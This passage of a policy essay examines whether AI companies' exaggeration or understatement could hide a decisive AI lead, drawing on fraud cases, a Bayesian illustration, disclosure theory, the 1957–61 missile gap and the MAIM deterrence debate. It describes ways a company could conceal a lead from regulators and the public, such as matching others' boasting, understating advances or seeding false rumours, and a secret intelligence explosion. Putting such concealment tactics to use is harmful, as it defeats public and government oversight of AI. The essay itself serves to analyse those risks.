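Matthew Podolsky, then the acting US attorney in Manhattan, argued that deception like Nate's "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs". Cognition's rising valuation suggests that any such effect was small, at least for AI companies with a product to show.

### Why understatement goes unpunished

In every SEC and FTC case above except Rytr, where the FTC withdrew its order, a company or its founder allegedly promised more than they delivered. Anthropic probably understated its research speed-up. METR criticized the statement, but Anthropic faced no known penalty.

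The law treats overstatement and understatement differently largely because of who loses money. Investors who buy shares because of an inflated claim pay too much and can sue, while those who buy after an understatement get a bargain. Shareholders who sold too cheaply may have a grievance, but few people trade a private company's shares. Rivals, foreign governments and the public may badly need an accurate figure, but they usually have no legal claim against a company that gave them a low one.

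Overstatement is legally risky even for a private company. The SEC (2025) charged the founder of Nate, which it noted was privately held. So a company unsure whether AI has sped up its research by a factor of 1.9 or 2.1 takes less legal risk by publishing the lower figure, or nothing.

The gap narrows somewhat when a company goes public, because many more people can then lose money by selling too cheaply. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency is also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. Woodcock said his main concern was accurate disclosure of material information, meaning facts that matter to investors. In principle, that covers claims that understate a company's AI as well as those that exaggerate it.

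### Cases that never came to light

All of these cases came to light, so they can't show how often AI companies exaggerate or how long they usually get away with it. If companies staged 20 demos, and reporters exposed five within a month but nobody ever exposed the other 15, someone looking only at the known cases would conclude that staged demos always come out within a month. Nate's alleged deception lasted more than two years even though it used hundreds of contractors, so one that needed only a video editor could easily last longer.

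Companies that fail are also more likely to end up in court. Nate's investors lost their money, and the charges came two years after the company closed. If its AI had started working in 2021, Saniger could have let the contractors go, and nobody would have had much reason to ask about his 2020 figures. Fraud cases therefore over-represent technology that never worked. The six cases in the table have the opposite bias, because they involve prominent companies in a fast-moving field, where an inflated claim had a good chance of soon coming true.

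The table also cannot show what share of AI announcements are false, because accurate announcements that nobody doubts attract little attention and rarely become cases.

Understatement is the hardest error to find because customers can try a product and complain if it falls short of its claims, but they can't try a company's internal work. The public learned that Anthropic had understated its progress only because the company let METR compare its public risk report with a private one. METR studied only Anthropic, so the single "too low" in the table doesn't show how often other developers understate their progress.

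## Whether exaggeration makes a decisive lead easier to hide

As far as anyone knows, no company or state has ever had a decisive lead in AI, so there is no record of how outsiders react to one. A simple calculation can still show how much exaggeration might matter, and the Cold War includes a real example of a state that exaggerated its strength for years.

### An illustration with assumed numbers

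The numbers in this illustration are all assumed. On 1,000 occasions, outsiders wonder whether a company has a decisive lead, and on 20 of them it does, so the probability before any announcement is 2%. A company with a decisive lead announces a breakthrough 90% of the time, which makes 18 announcements.

Suppose a company has a decisive lead on 20 of 1,000 occasions and announces a breakthrough on 18 of those 20. If companies without such a lead announce breakthroughs only 10% of the time, they add 98 announcements on the other 980 occasions. Leaders then make 18 of the 116 announcements, so hearing one raises the probability that the company has a decisive lead from 2% to about 16%. If the others announce breakthroughs 60% of the time, they add 588 announcements, and hearing one raises the probability only to about 3%. If they announce breakthroughs as often as leaders do, the probability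 stays at 2%.

Suppose an independent evaluator tests every company that makes an announcement. The test detects 80% of decisive leads and wrongly reports one for 5% of companies without one. When the others boast 60% of the time, the test flags about 14 of the 18 leaders and about 29 of the 588 other companies. A positive result raises the probability that a company has a decisive lead from 3% to about 33%.

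| How often companies without a decisive lead announce a breakthrough | Probability of a decisive lead after an announcement | After a positive test as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 75% |
| 60% | 3% | 33% |
| 90% | 2% | 25% |

A positive test is 16 times as likely if the company has a decisive lead as if it doesn't, so it is much stronger evidence than any announcement in the table. But exaggeration still matters after the test, because an official who would act only if a decisive lead were more likely than not would act in the first row but not in the second, given the same positive result. A second positive test would raise the 33% to about 89% if its errors were independent of the first test's.

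The starting figure of 2% could be far too high or too low. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage over other states will be possible, because the leading state would have to limit retaliation by a nuclear-armed rival to a bearable level. Exaggeration would also make a large difference to someone who started at 20%. An announcement would raise their estimate to 69% if boasting were rare, but only to 27% if it were common.

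The illustration's least realistic feature is that it treats all announcements alike. Mathematicians believed OpenAI's claim about the unit distance conjecture because it came with a proof, regardless of what other companies had been saying. The table applies best to claims that come with little evidence, such as a statement that AI has greatly accelerated a company's research.

### Disbelief and camouflage

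Exaggeration could help hide a decisive lead in two ways. The leader might want people to believe its claims, but people might mistake them for more hype. Or the leader might want to go unnoticed, and do so by making claims like everyone else's.

Claude Mythos Preview met similar disbelief from some critics, who dismissed it as marketing, but its advance was nowhere near a decisive lead. An employee trying to warn the public might find disbelief harder to overcome than the company would. The company can invite outside testers, while the employee's best evidence, such as logs of the AI doing the research, would usually be confidential.

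A company could hide its lead by saying nothing if nobody in its industry boasted, but silence stands out where boasting is normal. Suppose 90% of companies without a decisive lead announce breakthroughs, while the leader does so only 10% of the time. The leader is then nine times as likely to be silent as the others, so a company's silence raises the probability that it has a decisive lead from 2% to about 16%, the same increase that an announcement produced when boasting was rare. The leader can avoid this by boasting as often as everyone else.

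Exaggeration makes a decisive lead easier to hide, though a company could hide one without it. A quiet company finds it harder to attract customers, staff and investors, but when everyone exaggerates, a leader can keep promoting its products as usual without revealing its lead. It could also understate its most important advance, since the law punishes overstatement far more readily than understatement. A more cynical company might spread false rumours of breakthroughs so that a real leak would sound like another rumour. There is no public evidence that any AI company has done this.

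If AI companies stopped exaggerating, a company with a decisive lead would find it much easier to be believed. But a company that wanted to hide its lead could say nothing instead of boasting, and outsiders would then need evidence that did not depend on its announcements to detect the lead.

### Why a leader might not offer proof

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the unravelling argument in 1981. If it is right, exaggeration should not matter, because companies with real advances will prove them and outsiders can ignore everyone's boasts.

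Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a game. A computer gives one player a secret number from 1 to 5. The player can report the number truthfully or stay silent, but can't lie. A second player then guesses the number. The first player earns more when the guess is higher, and the second earns more when the guess is closer to the secret number.

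If everyone stayed silent, the best guess of any player's number would be the average, 3. A player with a 4 or a 5 would do better by reporting it. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, and the best guess would fall to 2, so a player with a 3 would report as well. That would leave 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a player with a 2 would report too. In the end only players with a 1 would have no reason to report, and everyone else would know that a silent player has a 1.

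In the laboratory, players kept quiet more often than the theory predicts, and guessers consistently guessed too high when players stayed silent. This persisted through 45 rounds in which people kept switching roles. Guessers improved when Jin and colleagues revealed the secret number after every round, or showed them how often players with each number had reported it.

Outsiders rarely get that kind of help with AI companies. They seldom learn later what a silent company had at the time, and nobody can work out how often the strongest companies disclose without first knowing which ones are strongest. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about hidden leads, because the guessers overrated silent players. It shows that a mixture of good and bad results can stay undisclosed even when disclosure is free and nobody can lie.

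AI companies have reasons to withhold proof of their advances. Proof can be dangerous to publish, as with the unfixed software flaws that Mythos Preview found. It can also help competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about its research. Jin and colleagues list another reason from earlier work: a firm may withhold good news because sharing it would lead people to expect more, and to draw conclusions when the news stopped. If a company published its research speed-up every quarter, for example, people would probably notice when it stopped.

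AI companies also have several audiences that want different things. Proof that AI had made a company's research ten times faster would delight its investors, but it might alarm regulators and push rivals to spend more. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that silence can be the safe choice for a firm that is unsure what its audience wants. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) warns that developers can also be selective about what they disclose through benchmark scores and model cards, the documents that describe their models, because disclosure is largely voluntary.

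The unravelling argument fails for a company that would rather be underestimated. If every company wanted to look weak, unravelling could in theory run backwards. The weakest company would prove its weakness, the next weakest would follow, and outsiders would come to suspect that the silent companies were strong. But weakness is much harder to prove than strength. A company can prove that its AI can do a task by having it do the task in front of witnesses. If the AI fails, that might only mean the company used an older model or didn't try very hard.

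Outside assessors could make a company's silence more informative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers placing them inside AI companies and sets out several ways to handle their findings. Under one, the company could block publication but would still have to disclose that the assessment had taken place, along with its purpose and dates. Outsiders would then know that the company had withheld specific findings, but not whether it was hiding bad news, a trade secret or a lead.

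### What outsiders can see besides announcements

Revenue and computing purchases are harder to fake than announcements. But a company that kept its best AI for its own research would earn no direct revenue from it, and its computing purchases would reflect its budget and hopes more than what its AI could do. A data centre also looks much the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or running thousands of AI systems that do research.

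People who work at AI companies see far more than outsiders do. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates this advantage in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He asks how many months into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful for his work as an insider's knowledge. His median guess is 2.5 months, which he says is similar to what staff at AI companies told him.

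That estimate is lower than it would be for most outsiders, because Shlegeris often talks to people at these companies and hears their gossip. It also measures how useful the information is for making AI safer, not how far internal models are ahead of public ones. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* estimates that a leading capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is announced. Both figures are informed guesses.

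Some past delays were longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It also kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months, by Shlegeris's count. He thinks competition now forces companies to release models sooner, and that even insiders are often surprised by what rivals have built.

A delay of a few months would matter much more if AI greatly accelerated research. A company working ten times as fast would make as much progress in 2.5 months as it would have made in 25 months at its previous pace. California already requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from the models they use internally. A company working at that speed would make two and a half years of progress between reports.

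The delay might also grow. Shlegeris expects a company that is safely ahead to feel less pressure to release its models. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that such a company would also have a good reason to withhold them, since releasing them would mean selling its competitors the tool that put it ahead. They describe policymakers as "flying blind" about what the most advanced internal systems can do.

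### Could a company keep it secret?

Some researchers worry that a company could go through an entire "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly builds better AI, without the public finding out, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Large companies leak, and hundreds of employees might notice that research had suddenly sped up. Foreign intelligence services would be watching. The company would need enormous amounts of money, which is easier to raise with impressive results. It might also need to release its newest models to millions of customers to keep improving them.

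But if AI did most of the research, few people would need to know about it. A company can record everything an AI worker does and erase its memory afterwards, which it can't do to a human researcher. The company could raise money by selling weaker models, and it would have built most of its data centres before the explosion began. AI Futures Project predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the new systems could be trusted. It expects the company's leaders to keep quiet because they would fear a public backlash, faster-moving rivals and a government shutdown.

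So far, the leading companies have disclosed a lot. OpenAI announced its strongest mathematical results before it released the model that produced them, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Both companies had commercial reasons to disclose this, so their openness is weak evidence about what a company would do once it no longer needed outside money, or once it feared that the government would intervene.

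A secret may also be kept from some outsiders and not others. AI Futures Project notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, worked hard to stay hidden from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding. Stalin still ended up better informed about it than Congress was. Rival governments with good spies might similarly know about a hidden lead in AI, while legislators and the public had little but company announcements to go on. Exaggeration would mislead people in that position the most.

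### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Exaggeration can also make rivals believe in a lead that doesn't exist. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then began to boast that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts. When his son asked why he was exaggerating, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

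In February 1959 Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. According to a CIA history in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the agency's analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. This idea became known as the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign.

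The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces the official American estimates of Soviet ICBMs. In December 1957, soon after Sputnik, intelligence officials thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they predicted 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 they cut the figure to between 10 and 25, which later proved somewhat high. According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960.

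The correction came mostly from satellites. The first fully successful American spy satellite mission, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights. As later missions covered more of the country, analysts ruled out many suspected missile sites. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also reported in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing.

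Boasting was only one cause of the overestimate. The CIA's account puts more weight on Sputnik and on the lack of information from inside the Soviet Union. Analysts had no firm evidence that the missiles were in place, but they reasoned that some could still be there. Many early estimates also gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build, and politicians compared it with the number the United States planned to build. The US Air Force, which produced the highest estimates, stood to gain a larger budget from them.

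Khrushchev's boasts worked partly because they followed a real success. The first Soviet ICBM could cross the world, but it was so unwieldy that Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. Outsiders had seen the missile test and the satellite, and took them as evidence of a large missile force that did not exist.

The same Soviet exaggeration also obscured a real American lead. The United States had its first ICBM ready for use in September 1959, and it never had fewer deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap. Bird and Bird note that few people recognised this at the time, partly because American launch failures were public. But the United States was not trying to hide its lead, so the case provides little evidence about how well a deliberate attempt would work.

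Military analysts also had a reason to prefer high estimates, because overlooking a real missile force could have been catastrophic. An investor or newspaper reader who wrongly dismisses an AI company's claim has less to lose personally. The same exaggerated claim might therefore leave the public unmoved but frighten a rival government.

The satellites could settle the question because ICBMs needed large, fixed launch sites, and analysts knew from photographs of the Soviet test range what to look for. But the analysts had to show that missiles were absent from a huge country. The September 1961 estimate, published in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, claimed good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The same evidence supported the earlier estimate of about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe.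 The head of Air Force intelligence still disagreed about the ICBMs and thought the Soviet Union had had about 50 launchers that summer.

### Watching a rival state's AI

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, states would deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed close to it. This would work only if states could tell how close their rivals were, which is a problem because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show how capable the AI inside it is.

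Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't reliably monitor each other's AI progress. Chips and data centres are easiest to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had cost far less than its American rivals, and senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them. Arnold adds that progress could come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and that they would have to watch many laboratories. Spying could also provoke a conflict, since the same information would help the spying state catch up.

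Arnold describes two errors American officials could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new kind of model until it was too late. A leading state could encourage the second error with disinformation understating its progress. Commercial hype would make either error easier to make, by producing false alarms and by giving officials a reason to ignore true ones.

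In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say that in most projections AI takes months to years to reach superintelligence once it does all the research itself, which would leave rivals time to act. The data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and security at most AI companies is lax enough for a determined state to spy on them. They also want states to agree on inspections and other ways to verify what each is doing.

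This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, because abandoning the plan would not make rivals any easier to see. But making it means largely conceding Arnold's point about visibility. The size of a data centre helps a state decide what to sabotage, but not whether sabotage is necessary. The best reason to think that a rival government would notice a lead is that companies' security is lax, but they are under pressure to fix that. Inspections would help much more, but states have not agreed to them.

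*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies a further difficulty. AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a rival crosses a line. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that states could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI objects that a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to detect. It would prefer states to limit advanced chips and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. Such limits would make it harder for anyone to gain a decisive lead, so states would have less need to recognise one.

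A rival government could also mistake a company's exaggeration for a state's strength. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated a private company's achievement as a sign of American state power when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go. Patell and Guest warn that a government might attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage even if no such advantage was possible. An AI company could make that danger worse by hinting at such an advantage to impress investors.

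### How quickly a lead could be used

Outsiders would have more time to notice a lead in AI if whoever held it needed a long time to benefit from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what the technology can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But a hospital or a factory has to change how it works before it benefits much from a better model.

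The first Soviet ICBM shows the same delay. It gave the Soviet Union a real technical lead in 1957 but added very little to its military strength for several years. If a lead in AI spreads through the economy slowly, its holder will have to win customers, sign contracts and retrain workers, all of which outsiders can see. Rivals will also have time to catch up. On this view, the 2% in the illustration may be too high.

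The argument is weaker for uses that don't require anyone else to change. An AI company that uses its own models to speed up its research can adopt each new one the day it is ready. Someone who uses AI to attack other people's computers doesn't have to wait for the victims to adopt anything either. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, a gap that could slow research that depends on good judgement.

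They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Repairing vulnerable software, for example, protects people even if they have underestimated an attacker's abilities, and the work can start before anyone knows which company is ahead.
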